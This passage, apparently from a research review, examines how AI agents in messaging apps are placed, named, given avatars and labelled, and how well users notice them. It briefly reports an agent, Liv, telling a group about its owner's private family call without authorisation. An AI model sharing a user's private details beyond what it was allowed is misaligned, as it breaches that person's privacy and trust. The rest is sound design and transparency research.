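Johnson and colleagues also coded the conversations turn by turn. The way people talked to and about Lisa differed by 1.8 standard deviations between the table and the private room. Some of that gap follows from the set-up, since nobody in the private room could address Lisa in front of their partner. The overall pattern of conversation differed by 0.82 standard deviations. The three versions changed both Lisa's position and the participants' control over it, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also used speech and only two people at a time, and people in a text group of fifteen might well be less polite.

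An agent that works for one person but is a full member of a group can also tell the others too much. When a friend proposed lunch on a Friday, Liv told the group that the day looked open apart from a family call at 11pm. Borges hadn't authorised it to share that. Slack asks developers to make agents aware of their audience because something an agent learned in a private chat may not be fit for a channel.

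### A silent member of the group

An agent that reads a group's messages but seldom posts gives users the fewest cues. It may appear in the member list, but few people read that list without a reason. Operators can sensibly choose this placement for a bot that removes spam or keeps a list of reminders, because it has to follow the conversation but has little to add to it.

The best evidence on noticing such bots comes from *Bot Among Us* (Chou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 374 people in October 2024. About 65 per cent answered about WhatsApp, 22 per cent about Discord and 11 per cent about Telegram. Fewer than half always or usually checked for bots when they joined a group, and about one in ten never did. Respondents were no more careful in private groups of friends and family than in public ones. About half said they checked when someone added a new bot, though they would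 first have to notice the addition. Only 13 to 15 per cent rechecked from time to time for changes.

Some participants didn't check because they saw no threat in bots, or because they had joined the group to talk to people and didn't think about anything else. Others trusted their friends or the group's administrators to choose safe bots. One participant said bots were so common that "I often don't register their presence".

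Some people thought they had no need to check for bots because bots are easy to notice, since they greet new members, answer instantly or carry a label. But that describes only the bots they had noticed. A bot that only listens can go unnoticed until it posts, and by then people may already have shared something sensitive.

For their survey, Chou and colleagues recruited only people who had already seen or used bots in a messaging app, which left out anyone who had shared groups with bots and never noticed them. The survey therefore can't show how many users miss bots, even though its abstract describes many users as unaware of bots in their groups. The sample was also young, and nearly two thirds had technical work experience, so ordinary users may well check less. Most of the bots participants described were simpler than today's agents. They ran games, played music or welcomed newcomers,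 which makes them easier to spot than an agent that chats like a person.

Even among these participants, only 41.7 per cent correctly identified which messages bots on their platform could access. The most common mistake on WhatsApp and Discord was to think that a bot can access only the messages it needs for its job. Many Telegram users wrongly believed that deleting a message also removes it from the bot. A bot can keep any message it has received, and Telegram doesn't notify it of deletions.

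Discord users did best on this question, at 58 per cent, compared with 45 per cent on Telegram and 36 per cent on WhatsApp. Chou and colleagues suspect that Discord users know more because Discord officially supports bots, whereas WhatsApp groups had only userbots. But Discord and Telegram users also had a better chance of being marked correct. What a bot can read on those platforms depends on its settings, so two answers could count as correct, while on WhatsApp only one did. That answer, that bots can read every message including those later deleted, was chosen by 43 per cent of users on Discord, 36 per cent on WhatsApp and 33 per cent on Telegram. Official support may still help users understand what bots can read, but these results are weak evidence for it.

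After Chou and colleagues explained to survey respondents what bots can access, the share who said it raised privacy concerns rose from 64.3 to 73.2 per cent. About 68 per cent said they would avoid sensitive or controversial topics with a bot present. These figures exclude Discord users because the survey had described Discord's rules misleadingly. Survey answers are a poor guide to what people do in a busy group chat, but members who don't know a bot is present can't choose to avoid those topics because of it.

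Chou and colleagues turned their findings into a model with five stages:

1. The user notices that a bot is in the group.
2. They understand what it can access.
3. They see a realistic privacy risk.
4. They decide to protect themselves.
5. They change what they do.

People can stop at any stage of the model. Someone may notice the bot but assume it can't see private remarks, or see the risk but feel powerless because the group matters too much to leave. The model has no stage for remembering, so it leaves out members who notice a silent bot and later forget it is there.

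Chou and colleagues recommend that platforms mark bots consistently wherever they appear and notify every member when someone adds one, explaining what it can read. They also recommend that the app show users which bots will be able to read a message while they are writing it. This last measure suits silent bots best, because it reminds people before they send the message and doesn't depend on the bot posting anything. None of these measures works for userbots, which the platform treats as people, so Chou and colleagues want platforms to look for them and potentially ban them.

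They also advise designers to think of a bot as more like a smart speaker in a shared room than another member of the group. It may be listening to everyone, including people who never agreed to have it there. Borges and Gill similarly distinguish consent to an agent's presence from consent to what it does with the messages. Liv's groups could agree to have an agent in the chat without understanding that one member would own its memory of everything they said. OpenAI avoided this problem when it introduced group chats in ChatGPT, where the assistant doesn't use anyone's personal memory or form new memories from the conversation.

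### How much placement matters

Borges and Gill make the boldest claim for placement. They list six "identity markers" which, taken together, lead people to stop seeing an agent as a tool and start treating it as somebody:

- a human-like name
- a recognisable picture
- an entry in the user's phone contacts
- a personality modelled on a particular person
- membership of groups that include the user's friends
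- memory that lasts from one conversation to the next

They class four of these markers, all but the name and the personality, as "infrastructural", meaning that these markers place the agent among the user's contacts and relationships. They argue that earlier research looked almost entirely at cues inside the chat window, such as a displayed name or an informal tone, and that the infrastructural markers are now the decisive ones.

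Liv ran on Claude, which Borges had used in a browser for years without it feeling as real. Borges thinks Liv's membership of the group chats probably made the biggest difference, because seeing friends joke with Liv and test it made it feel more real than any technical ability had. After a service outage, one friend checked that Liv was "okay". Two of the twelve people who answered the written questions worked on AI systems professionally, and technical knowledge didn't seem to make respondents any less likely to talk about Liv this way.

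These observations show that adults who know what an agent is can come to talk about it as a member of their group. They can't show that placement was the cause, because the identity markers arrived almost together. Liv went live on 8 February 2026, joined its first group the next day, got its own number on 12 February and received a picture after that. Liv could also do things that Claude in a browser could not, such as buying a web domain or sending a reminder. These are very useful capabilities, though Borges and Gill count them as a difference in identity.

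One of Borges and Gill's own examples suggests that placement matters less than other identity cues. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, thousands of users mourned the old model, and some had given it a name. Borges and Gill cite this as proof that identity matters more than capability. But GPT-4o had no phone number and no place in a group of the user's friends. If people grew that attached to a chatbot in its own app, then name, style and long use can create strong attachment regardless of where the agent appears.

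The evidence also comes from only one builder and twelve acquaintances, with a single coder and no comparison group. It leaves out friends who disliked the idea and stayed away, and Borges sells a commercial version of Liv. To their credit, Borges and Gill say what would refute their argument. If people talk about agents as somebody just as often when those agents have no contact entry and share no group with their friends, the infrastructural markers add nothing. Borges and Gill leave that experiment to future work, so the claim that placement outweighs on-screen cues is still a hypothesis.

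### Weighing convenience against anthropomorphism

Operators say that agents belong in familiar channels because the work is already there. Slack, which sells that placement, says in an article that an agent learns quickly where it can draw on a company's messages, documents and meeting notes. The placement is also convenient for users. Liv's reminders reached Borges in an app that was already open, and Koala's users preferred brainstorming with it to brainstorming without it.

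People give an agent in a group more attention than they want to, partly out of politeness towards each other, and they often don't know what a silent agent can read. The evidence for these two practical problems is stronger than the evidence for the usual worry that a familiar channel encourages anthropomorphism. Neither problem requires anyone to believe that the agent has feelings, so a more impersonal name or a cog icon would not solve them.

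Operators can keep most of the convenience of an agent and still avoid much of the trouble. The agent can send reminders in an individual chat with the person who set it up, which involves nobody else. In a group, an agent that waits to be called and then answers in a thread interrupts less than one that posts unprompted, and the request shows why it is there. If the agent must stay in the group between requests, operators can limit which messages it receives. Telegram's bots, for example, by default receive only messages that mention them or contain one of their commands. Forgetting that such a bot is present matters much less, because most of what members write never reaches it.

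## Choosing the agent's name and avatar

An agent in an inbox or a group has a name and an avatar (the small picture beside the name), just as people do. Users see both before they open the conversation, and in a long list they see little else. Honest operators still have to choose them, even though a dishonest operator can fake either one in seconds.

### The options

Operators can choose from four main kinds of name. A function name describes the job, like Calendar Assistant. A product name, like Asana AI, identifies the software or the company behind it. An invented name, like Koala for IBM's brainstorming agent, does neither, but few people would expect a colleague to have it. A human first name, like Emma, could easily belong to a colleague. These kinds can overlap. Devin and Claude are AI products, but someone who has never heard of them will take both for human first names.

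The avatar can be a logo, a robot, a cartoon or a human face. A logo shows which company is behind an account but not whether an employee or software is writing. A robot suggests software, while a human face suggests a person. A cartoon animal is ambiguous because many people use one as their own profile picture.

Sometimes the user chooses the agent's name and avatar, as in WhatsApp's test of third-party agents. Chaves and Gerosa (2020) reviewed 56 studies of text chatbots in *How should my chatbot interact?* and listed customisable agents among the ways to make a chatbot more personal. A messaging app can let users customise an avatar without offering human faces. In the experiment behind *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), some participants picked their chatbot's avatar from a gallery of seven animals. Others wrote a description, such as "a wise old owl wearing reading glasses", and an image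 model drew it for them.

An agent that joins a group needs a name that makes sense to members who did not choose it. A name that one user picked for private reasons may mean nothing to anyone else.

### Experiments on names, pictures and style

In *Living up to the chatbot hype*, Araujo (2018) had 175 people change the delivery address of an imaginary flower order by chatting with a bot. Some talked to Emma, which wrote informally and used a greeting and a goodbye to begin and end the chat. The rest talked to ChatBotX, which wrote formally and used the commands "start" and "quit" instead. Neither bot had a picture.

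Participants rated Emma 1.17 points more human-like on a seven-point scale, about two thirds of a standard deviation. They also rated Emma 1.39 points out of ten higher on qualities such as friendliness. Among participants who had read before the chat that the agent was "powered by artificial intelligence", Emma's lead in human-likeness was 1.65 points, so people can evidently know an agent is AI and still call it human-like.

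Emma didn't reliably improve people's satisfaction with the shop or their attitude towards it. Araujo reports that they felt more emotionally connected to it, by about half a point out of seven, but this result looks too precise to rely on. Its standard error, which measures its uncertainty, is 0.041, while those for satisfaction and attitude are both above 0.18, even though the same people gave all three ratings on similar scales.

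Emma and ChatBotX differed in both name and style, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Go and Sundar (2019), in *Humanizing chatbots*, varied three cues separately. Penn State's *Adding human touch to unchatty chatbots may lead to bigger letdown* describes how 141 people used an online shop's live chat to ask about a camera for a friend's birthday. A message told them they were talking to either a chatbot or a person, though a person wrote the replies in every version. They saw either a humanlike avatar or a plain speech bubble. For some participants, the replies repeated part of what they had just written, which made the chat feel more responsive.

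In one experiment, an unresponsive chat disappointed people more when it came with a humanlike avatar. Sundar's explanation is that a human-looking avatar leads people to expect a lively exchange. The experiment had eight versions with only about 18 people in each, so the results for any particular combination are rather uncertain, but the explanation is plausible. An operator who puts a smiling face on a limited bot raises expectations that the bot can't meet.

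Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,256 participants, most of them American. Each participant asked an AI financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser was named "bot#156" or "David", its picture showed a computer or a man, and its style was either distant and procedural or friendly, with small talk. Each participant saw one of the eight combinations and rated how human-like the adviser seemed on a seven-point scale.

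| Cue | Rating with the machine version | Rating with the human version | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 3.71 | 4.00 | 0.18 |
| Picture | 3.75 | 3.95 | 0.13 |
| Name | 3.85 | 3.86 | 0.005 |

Style had the largest effect, but it was small. The picture's effect was borderline statistically significant, and the name made almost no difference. Each side of the comparison had more than 600 people, so the name's true effect is unlikely to be more than about 0.2 points in either direction.

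The adviser with all three human cues scored 0.57 points higher than the one with none, about half of Emma's lead over ChatBotX. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in their tasks, participants and questions, but people may have become harder to impress since 2018, now that almost every chatbot writes fluently.

### Why the effects of cues don't add up

In Reani and colleagues' experiment, a human name and photo did not make an adviser with a machine-like style seem more human. The adviser with David's name and a man's photo scored about 0.08 points lower than bot#156, which had a computer picture and the same style, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

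*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) gives a clearer example. The experiment presented a chatbot with either a chatbot's identity or a human one, and varied how much emotion it expressed and whether it used nonverbal cues. These are the average ratings of how human it seemed:

| Other cues | Chatbot identity | Human identity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
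| Little emotion, no nonverbal cues | 1.98 | 2.97 | +0.99 |
| Little emotion, nonverbal cues | 2.67 | 3.18 | +0.51 |
| Much emotion, no nonverbal cues | 3.64 | 4.17 | +0.53 |
| Much emotion, nonverbal cues | 4.49 | 4.25 | −0.24 |

The last column shows that a human identity added about a point when little else about the chatbot seemed human, and nothing when plenty did, so the effects of the cues don't simply add up. Emotional language again had a larger effect than identity, raising the rating by 1.44 points when averaged over the other conditions, compared with 0.45 for a human identity.

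The chatbot's identity also affected how much practical help people gave it, but only when it expressed a lot of emotion. People then scored 4.45 and 4.27 on this measure with the human identity, compared with 3.84 and 3.90 with the chatbot identity.

The best-known study of these combinations, *Texting with Humanlike Conversational Agents* (Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl, 2021), divides cues into identity cues such as a name or gender, verbal cues such as small talk, and nonverbal cues such as emoticons and typing indicators. According to Borges and Gill's summary, nonverbal cues made an agent seem less human when used alone but more human when combined with identity or verbal cues. In the 2025 ratings, however, nonverbal cues alone raised the score from 1.98 to 2.67. Designers can be fairly confident that cues interact, but they can't be confident of predicting how.

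The effect also depends on the agent's tasks, the user and the user's culture. Seeger and colleagues found that people's ratings depended heavily on whether the agent's tasks were typical of a computer or of a person, and on how inclined the user was to anthropomorphise. The same name could therefore work differently for a calendar agent than for one that offers emotional support. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) tested changes in features such as response speed, emoji and warmth. These changes made a chatbot seem more human, but their effects on engagement and trust differed between countries.

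### Does a human-like agent win trust?

*Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest summary of research up to 2021. This meta-analysis combines the results of earlier studies, covering 108 samples and 11,053 people who dealt with robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service. The more human-like people found the technology, the more willing they were to use it. The correlation was 0.35, so perceived humanness accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in willingness.

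The correlation with trust was weaker, at 0.19, and varied so much that Blut and colleagues expect it to range from −0.40 to 0.78 across settings. They found no link with negative feelings such as eeriness, which counts against the popular idea that people recoil from machines that seem almost human.

These figures are of little use to an operator naming a messaging agent. Nineteen of the 30 results on willingness to use came from physical robots. The design features that Blut and colleagues examined included bodies, voices, gestures and displays of emotion, but not names or profile photos. They also measured how human-like a robot seemed to people, not how human-like its makers had tried to make it. People who like an agent may rate it as more human, useful and trustworthy, which would produce a correlation even if human-like design had no effect.

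In Reani and colleagues' study, people who found the financial adviser more human-like trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust based on feelings. But none of the cues, alone or in combination, reliably changed either kind of trust.

The study could still have missed a small effect on trust. In its statistical model, each extra point of perceived humanness goes with 0.40 points of feeling-based trust. A friendly style raised humanness by only 0.29 points, so it would be expected to raise trust by about 0.12 points, which is roughly the margin of error in a sample of this size. The name David added nothing to humanness, so there is even less reason to expect it to raise trust.

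### Seeming human and being mistaken for a person

These experiments have a more basic limitation for anyone who wants users to know when they are dealing with a machine. Most of them measured how human an agent seemed to people who already knew it was a machine. Araujo's instructions called Emma a "virtual agent", and Reani and colleagues' participants knew that David was an AI adviser. A participant who gave such an agent four out of seven for human-likeness was judging its manner, not how likely it was to be a person.

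The finding that "David" made no difference doesn't show that a human name is harmless, because a name can't mislead people who already know they are dealing with AI. In an inbox, a user may have only the name and picture to judge by.

A few studies come closer to measuring mistakes about whether an agent is human. *Help! Is My Chatbot Falling Into the Uncanny Valley?* (2019) tested the effects of not telling users whether they were chatting with a bot or a human, but it had only 28 participants and was mainly about whether the uncertainty made them uneasy. Blut and colleagues cite 2017 research by Wünderlich and Paluch as evidence that chatbots can often convince customers they have been dealing with a human. That suggests such mistakes happen in customer service, but it doesn't show how much the name or picture contributes.

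Yan and colleagues counted mistakes about who was human, but everyone in their chats, human or not, had a plain first name, so names gave no clue. No experiment has yet given the same unmarked agent different names and pictures and then asked people whether they were writing to a person.

Even that experiment would miss the part of a naming rule's value that comes from many operators following it. Suppose that 100 of a user's 1,000 correspondents are agents, that 90 of those agents have function names, and that 9 of the 900 people also use accounts with such names, like Front Desk. Of the 99 accounts with function names, 90 would be agents, or 91 per cent. If only 10 of the agents had function names, the share would be about half.

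When most agents follow a naming rule, people are less likely to suspect the agents that break it. Reliable machine labels have the same drawback. In the first case, only 10 of the 901 correspondents with other names are agents.

### Slack's rules

Slack tells developers that an agent's name, avatar and description should immediately show what it does and that it is AI. It recommends names that emphasize function rather than personality, such as "Recruit Assistant" and "Deal Desk", and warns that human first names can "blur the line between person and agent". The avatar should be clearly non-human and suit the agent's purpose. The description should state what the agent does rather than what it is, so Slack prefers "Creates issues from Slack threads" to "An AI-powered project management assistant".

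The rule about avatars has the most experimental support. A man's photo made the financial adviser seem slightly more human, and Go and Sundar found that a humanlike avatar made an unresponsive chat more disappointing. This evidence is modest, and none of it concerns mistaken identity, but it tends to support Slack's advice.

However, a non-human avatar won't necessarily stop users from becoming attached to an agent. In *Wild Narratives* (Li, Patwari and Lee, 2024), 240 people chatted with a bot that told the story of a horse learning to carry a rider. Telling the story in the first person made the bot seem more like an animal, and emotional language increased people's empathy. An animal avatar can help users remember that they aren't writing to a person and still lead them to care about the agent.

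Slack's warning about first names is based on judgment. Only one of these experiments tested a name on its own, and it found no effect on perceived humanness. None tested whether a name causes mistakes. The warning is still sensible, because people use names to work out who is writing to them. But it is hard to apply, since the examples of good practice in Slack's own guide include agents called Devin and Claude.

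The preference for function names is also a judgment, because neither experiment tested the kind of name that Slack recommends. ChatBotX and bot#156 are machine names, but they don't describe the agent's job. People can tell from a function name what to ask for, but not always that they are asking a machine. Some companies have a deal desk staffed by people, and "Recruit Assistant" could be somebody's job title, so "Recruiting Bot" would be clearer.

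Slack's rule that descriptions should leave out what the agent is makes this ambiguity worse. "Creates issues from Slack threads" probably brings software to mind, but "Arranges meetings for the sales team" could equally describe a human assistant. A developer who follows the rule could easily end up with a name and description that both fit a person. A nine-word description such as "AI agent that arranges meetings for the sales team" tells readers both what the agent is and what it does.

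Conversational style had the largest effect on perceived humanness in the experiments, and none of these naming rules covers it. An agent called Calendar Assistant that chats about its weekend will probably seem more human than one called David that answers in short, formal sentences.

### The case for a human name

Operators have good reasons to give an agent a name like Emma. "Emma, can you move it to Friday?" is easier to write than the same request to the Enterprise Scheduling Assistant. In a workplace with six agents, people would also find it easier to remember which one had booked what if each had a distinct name, rather than all being called some kind of assistant.

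A human name may also make people more willing to use the agent. Chaves and Gerosa found that giving a chatbot an identity can increase engagement, and Blut and colleagues found a positive correlation between humanness and willingness to use. Companies have a commercial reason to care about this, because customers still tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Roschk and Hosseinpour, 2026) reports this tendency. Customers benefit too if a friendly name helps hesitant ones get a quick answer. A human name doesn't have to deceive anybody, since plenty of people talk to Siri by name without taking it for a person.

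Most of these benefits don't require a human name. "Koala" is as short and easy to remember as "Emma", and nobody will look for it in the staff directory. The evidence on engagement mostly concerns whole personalities or perceived humanness, not first names. Siri is also a special case because it is famous and built into the phone, whereas a new agent called Emma is unknown and may appear in the inbox between messages from two people.

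Names may help because they make any service feel more personal, rather than because they make machines seem human. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) mention earlier work suggesting that a name gives an automated agent a human touch, but they point out that customers also respond better to human employees who use their names.

Human names also carry stereotypes. Chaves and Gerosa cite research in which people preferred agents that matched the gender stereotype for the task, and they list negative stereotypes among the risks of giving a chatbot an identity. Blut and colleagues advise companies to use robots with a female look, name and voice, because humanness was more strongly linked to willingness to use female robots (0.52) than other robots (0.31), though the higher figure is based on only five samples. An operator who follows preferences of this kind will tend to give a secretary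 agent a woman's name and a financial adviser agent a man's name.

A human name helps the operator commercially only if it changes how customers behave, so an operator that sees no change loses nothing by dropping it. If customers do respond better, the operator needs to know whether the benefit comes partly from some of them mistaking Emma for a person.

### One scheduling agent with three identities

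Suppose a small architecture firm uses an agent to arrange site visits. A client who has never heard of the agent receives this message: "Thursday at 10 or Friday at 2 would work for the visit. Which do you prefer?" Only the name and avatar change in the cases below. The inferences are predictions, not experimental results.

| Name and avatar | What the client would probably infer | What the client could get wrong |
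|---|---|---|
| Calendar Assistant, with a calendar icon | An automated service that can book and move appointments | Thinking that a human assistant uses the account |
| Otto, with a cartoon robot | A piece of software with a friendly name and an unclear job | Taking Otto for an employee wherever the picture is missing |
| Sarah, with a photo of a smiling woman | An employee who knows the project and can use her judgment | Confiding in Sarah, or relying on her to pass on a concern |

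The name Sarah would probably cause the most serious mistakes. A client might say that Thursday is impossible because of a hospital appointment, and ask Sarah to keep that private. They might also mention that the builder seems to be cutting corners, and assume they have told an employee of the firm. If the agent can only book visits, nobody may ever act on the warning.

The name "Otto" depends heavily on the robot avatar to show that the agent is an AI. The avatar makes this clear in the chat, but people also use the name without it, as when the architect says on the phone, "Otto will find you a time." A designer can test for this problem by reading the name aloud in a sentence. "Calendar Assistant" is clearer but could still be a person's job title.

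The name "Otto, scheduling bot" would avoid most of these problems. Staff could still call the agent Otto, and clients would learn from the name alone that it is a bot that handles scheduling. The agent could keep its robot picture, which would then reinforce the name instead of correcting it.

The name Otto would mislead clients if the architect took over the conversation and replied under it. A client might dismiss a serious warning about the foundations because it seemed to come from a scheduling bot. Changing the name and avatar whenever the writer changes would prevent this, and some platforms allow it. *Which Factors Predict the Chat Experience* (2023) describes a bot on LINE, a messaging service widely used in Taiwan, that could change the name and picture on its replies and was used to present 20 chatbots to 120 people. The architecture firm would need only two identities, one for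 Otto and one for the architect.

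## Labels that say an account is automated

A machine label marks an account or a message as automated. Even if the architecture firm called its agent Sarah, the messaging app could put the word BOT beside the name. On several platforms the operator can't remove the label, so it can correct the impression given by a misleading name and photo. How well it does this depends on its wording, position and size, and on who decides which accounts get one.

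### Labels on six platforms

| Platform | Wording | Where users see it | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | APP | Beside the name on messages and in the member list | The platform |
| Slack | APP | Beside the name on messages | The platform |
| Telegram | bot | In a private chat, in place of "last seen", and at the end of the username | The platform |
| LINE | A status line, for example that the account is replying automatically | Under the account's name at the top of the chat, for unverified business accounts | The platform |
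| X | Automated | On the profile | The account's owner |
| Mastodon | Automated | On the profile | The account's owner |

Chou and colleagues compared Discord, Telegram and LINE, and found that only Discord made bots as visible as users expect. In private chats, Telegram shows a "bot" label where it would show when a person was last online. In Telegram groups, Chou and colleagues found no label on the messages themselves. The member list shows whether each bot "has access to messages", which is more useful than knowing that the account is a bot, but members have to open the list to see this.

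Telegram also builds a label into the account. According to Telegram's *Managed bots*, every bot's username must end in "bot". The rule doesn't cover the display name, which can be anything up to 64 characters long. An agent could therefore appear as Sarah in a conversation while its username is sarah_visits_bot.

LINE used to put a grey, blue or green shield beside the names of official accounts, which companies and shops use to message customers. Chou and colleagues saw the shield beside bots in group member lists, with no explanation of what it meant. Grey meant that LINE had not verified the account, but some users took any shield as a sign of approval. LY Corporation, which runs LINE, announced in *Verification Badges for 'LINE Official Accounts' Renewed* (2026) that it had abolished the grey badge in Japan on 1 April 2026.

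Unverified accounts now have a line of text under their name that their owners can't hide. *LINE official account certification has been revised and upgraded* (Claire, 2026) gives two examples from Taiwan. One reads "The official account is automatically replying to messages". The other is a warning that the account may not be able to reply immediately, so users can't tell from it whether a person or software will answer.

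The first of these lines describes the current conversation, whereas BOT and APP describe the account. It would suit the furniture shop, where the owner and an agent write under the same name at different times. But LINE requires this text only for unverified accounts, so a verified shop could apparently send automated replies with only a check mark beside its name. The change may also have made unverified bots harder to spot in groups, because the shield was the only mark Chou and colleagues found beside them in the member list, and the new text appears at the top of a chat with the account itself.

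### BOT, APP or AI

Discord used to label automated accounts BOT and now labels them APP. The user who started the support-forum thread *Change "app" back to "bot"* complained that the new word made it less clear what such a program could do. People were also unsure whether "app" meant the program or Discord's own app. These complaints show how the change can confuse people, but not how many it confused, because only a handful of users commented on this thread and a similar one.

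The APP label is ambiguous partly because Discord uses "app" for much more than bots. An app can be a program that moderates a chat, a quiz that opens in a window or a shared whiteboard. The word APP beside a name therefore shows that software is involved, but not that the software wrote the message. A newcomer who sees "Emma APP" could think a person called Emma wrote the message using an app. Discord itself still needs the old word, "bot". To remove an app from a server, as Discord calls its communities, administrators have to find "the app's bot" in the member list and kick it.

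The APP label also covers two ways of adding an app, which affect a group differently. An administrator can add an app to a whole server, where it appears as a member and can request permissions such as deleting messages. A user can also add an app to their own account and use it on any server they visit. In the second thread, *Change “APP” back to “BOT”*, a commenter describes running a command from a program called Labscore on a server whose administrators had never added it and would wonder where it came from.

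Another commenter suggests marking programs BOT when they belong to the server and APP when a user has brought them. That would help members who care about privacy. When Discord introduced apps for individual accounts, it explained that they couldn't get information about a server or about members who hadn't used them. The proposal doesn't settle how to label Labscore, which comes in both forms.

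Discord has some reason to avoid the word "bot". TwilightZebby, who maintains a community guide, explains that Discord calls these programs apps to separate them from malicious automated user accounts (userbots), which carry no label. Twitter users had also turned "bot" into an insult, which a company may not want beside its agent's name. But calling the programs apps to separate them from userbots helps only people who already know about userbots, and it replaces a word that everyone else understood.

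The label "AI" distinguishes an agent that can discuss a building project, and make mistakes about it, from a program that posts the weather every morning. "Bot" and "automated" cover both. Research on the wording of AI labels mostly concerns pictures and other posts. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes work by Epstein and colleagues, whose participants correctly linked "AI Generated" with content made by AI, and took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them.

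None of these studies compares the labels BOT, APP and AI beside a name in a chat. Going by their ordinary meanings, "AI agent" is the clearest label for software that holds conversations, and "bot" is clearer than "app" for simpler software.

### Position and size

In a private chat, a label at the top of the screen stays in view while the user reads. In a group, the top of the screen identifies the group, so the label has to go beside the agent's name on its messages. If the label appears only on a profile or in a member list, the people who see it are mostly those already suspicious enough to look.

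Labels on messages take up space and attention. In *Bot label on bot messages distracting in compact dark mode*, a Discord user complained that a white BOT label covered the time of each message. The user said they could look at nothing else when a bot posted several messages in a row, and asked Discord to keep only the blue bar beside the bot's name. This is one person's opinion of one display setting, and it also suggests that the label was noticeable, as intended. A designer could reduce the clutter by labelling only the first of several consecutive messages, as long as the label stays visible when someone scrolls down or follows a link to a later message in the series.

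A long account name can leave no room for the label beside it. Chou and colleagues found that Discord's APP label disappeared if a bot's name was long enough, so a malicious operator could have chosen a long name to hide the label. Discord fixed the bug before the researchers reported it. When space is short, an app should shorten the name and keep the label. Designers need to check this everywhere a name appears, including notifications and the inbox.

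Design also affects whether people believe a label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* summarises a comparison by Gamage and colleagues of ten AI labels that differed in tone, colour, icon, position and amount of detail. All ten led people to think that AI had made or edited the content, but people trusted some designs more than others. Apparently, people can understand the basic message of almost any visible label if they look at it.

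### Who applies the label

A platform can automatically label every account that an operator creates through its official system for bots. The operator has no control over the label, and users see the same word on every such account. But userbots never go through that system, so they don't get the label.

X leaves labelling to the account's owner, who can turn on an "Automated" label in the settings. The label, introduced in 2022 when X was still called Twitter, names the account of whoever is responsible for the bot, which the BOT and APP labels don't do. Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers, has a similar setting. Both settings let honest operators tell people more, but they are optional, so an operator who wants to pass for a person can leave them off.

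Some commenters on Discord's forum want to let developers choose between BOT and APP. The developer of a chatty agent could then pick the clearer word, but a less scrupulous developer would pick the vaguer one. A platform could limit the harm by offering a short list of labels that all plainly mean software.

If neither the platform nor the operator labels an account, users may turn to an outside tool such as Botometer, but such tools depend on the platform for data. People were still making about 520 checks a day with Botometer in June 2023. By early July, according to Elmas, the number had fallen to zero because Twitter had restricted access to its data.

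### Whether people notice and remember a label

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a prominent label with 1,500 British adults, who chatted with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. Another saw a card marked "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner that stayed on the screen throughout. A third saw the same card and banner, along with the bot's instructions.

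In the group that saw only the label, 97.8 per cent recalled it afterwards, but 29.5 per cent of those who saw no label also remembered one. Treating these figures as a hit rate and a false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 2.55, so people were very good at telling whether there had been a label. Across the two groups, 633 people remembered a label, and about 150 of them had not seen one. A designer who asks only the users of a labelled agent whether they saw the label will therefore overestimate how well it works.

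In every group, 98 to 99 per cent of people said they had talked to an AI chatbot, so the label gave them almost no new information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think people recognised the bot by its polished, fact-filled style. This may also explain the false memories, since people who feel sure they talked to an AI may assume they were told. The experiment shows that people remember a prominent label for a few minutes, but it can't show how much a label helps when an agent writes like a person, as Yan's did, and nobody expects a machine.

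People miss less prominent notices even when asked to read them. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people as they read news articles, some of which had a notice above them explaining how the newsroom had used AI. The researchers told participants to read the notice first, but six said they had missed or skipped it in at least one session.

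Prajod and colleagues left those six people out of their analysis. Among the rest, one-line notices went with longer gazes and more eye movements than either no notice or a detailed one. They suggest that a short notice makes readers curious without satisfying them. The effect was strongest for articles that AI had only edited, where the one-line notice was particularly vague, with its statement that an AI tool had helped to "add an extra layer to the editing process". The extra attention may have come from poor wording as much as from brevity. The measurements cover the notice and the article together, so it is unclear which of the two people found puzzling.

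Many participants wanted either a detailed notice or one they could open for more detail. In chat, a short label such as "AI agent" could stay beside the agent's name, and tapping it could show who runs the agent, what it can do and which messages it can read.

In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) tested labels on faces, which resemble the avatars in a contact list. Thirty people looked at real and AI-generated faces while the researchers recorded their eye movements and their brains' electrical activity. Each face was labelled "Made with AI", labelled "Made by a human" or left unlabelled, and some of the labels were wrong.

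Labels made people look at more points, for less time each. They didn't increase total viewing time or change how quickly people first looked at a face. Labelled faces also produced a stronger early brain response, of a kind researchers associate with noticing something unexpected. Wrong labels produced a stronger later response, which researchers associate with reconsidering.

Mitrevska and colleagues conclude that viewers have little basis for rejecting a wrong label, because the face offers no reliable clue. This seems inconsistent with their deliberate choice to keep AI faces that an earlier panel of 169 people had consistently judged to be AI-generated. Participants may have reconsidered wrong labels because they could see that the label didn't fit the face. They might not have doubted a wrong label on a more convincing face.

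The findings of the two eye-tracking studies apply only partly to chat. They suggest that a label affects where people look, and that a line of text above the content is easy to overlook. But the participants sat in a laboratory and looked at one article or face at a time. A user checking messages on a phone sees a small label beside a small picture, has something else to do, and may have seen the same label hundreds of times. Chat users therefore probably miss labels more often than the participants did.

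### What a label leaves unchanged

People who know they are dealing with a machine often respond to its messages much as they would without a label. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested this in group chats. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. In some groups, a bot named Alex joined in after two, five and eight minutes, each time with an argument nobody had mentioned yet.

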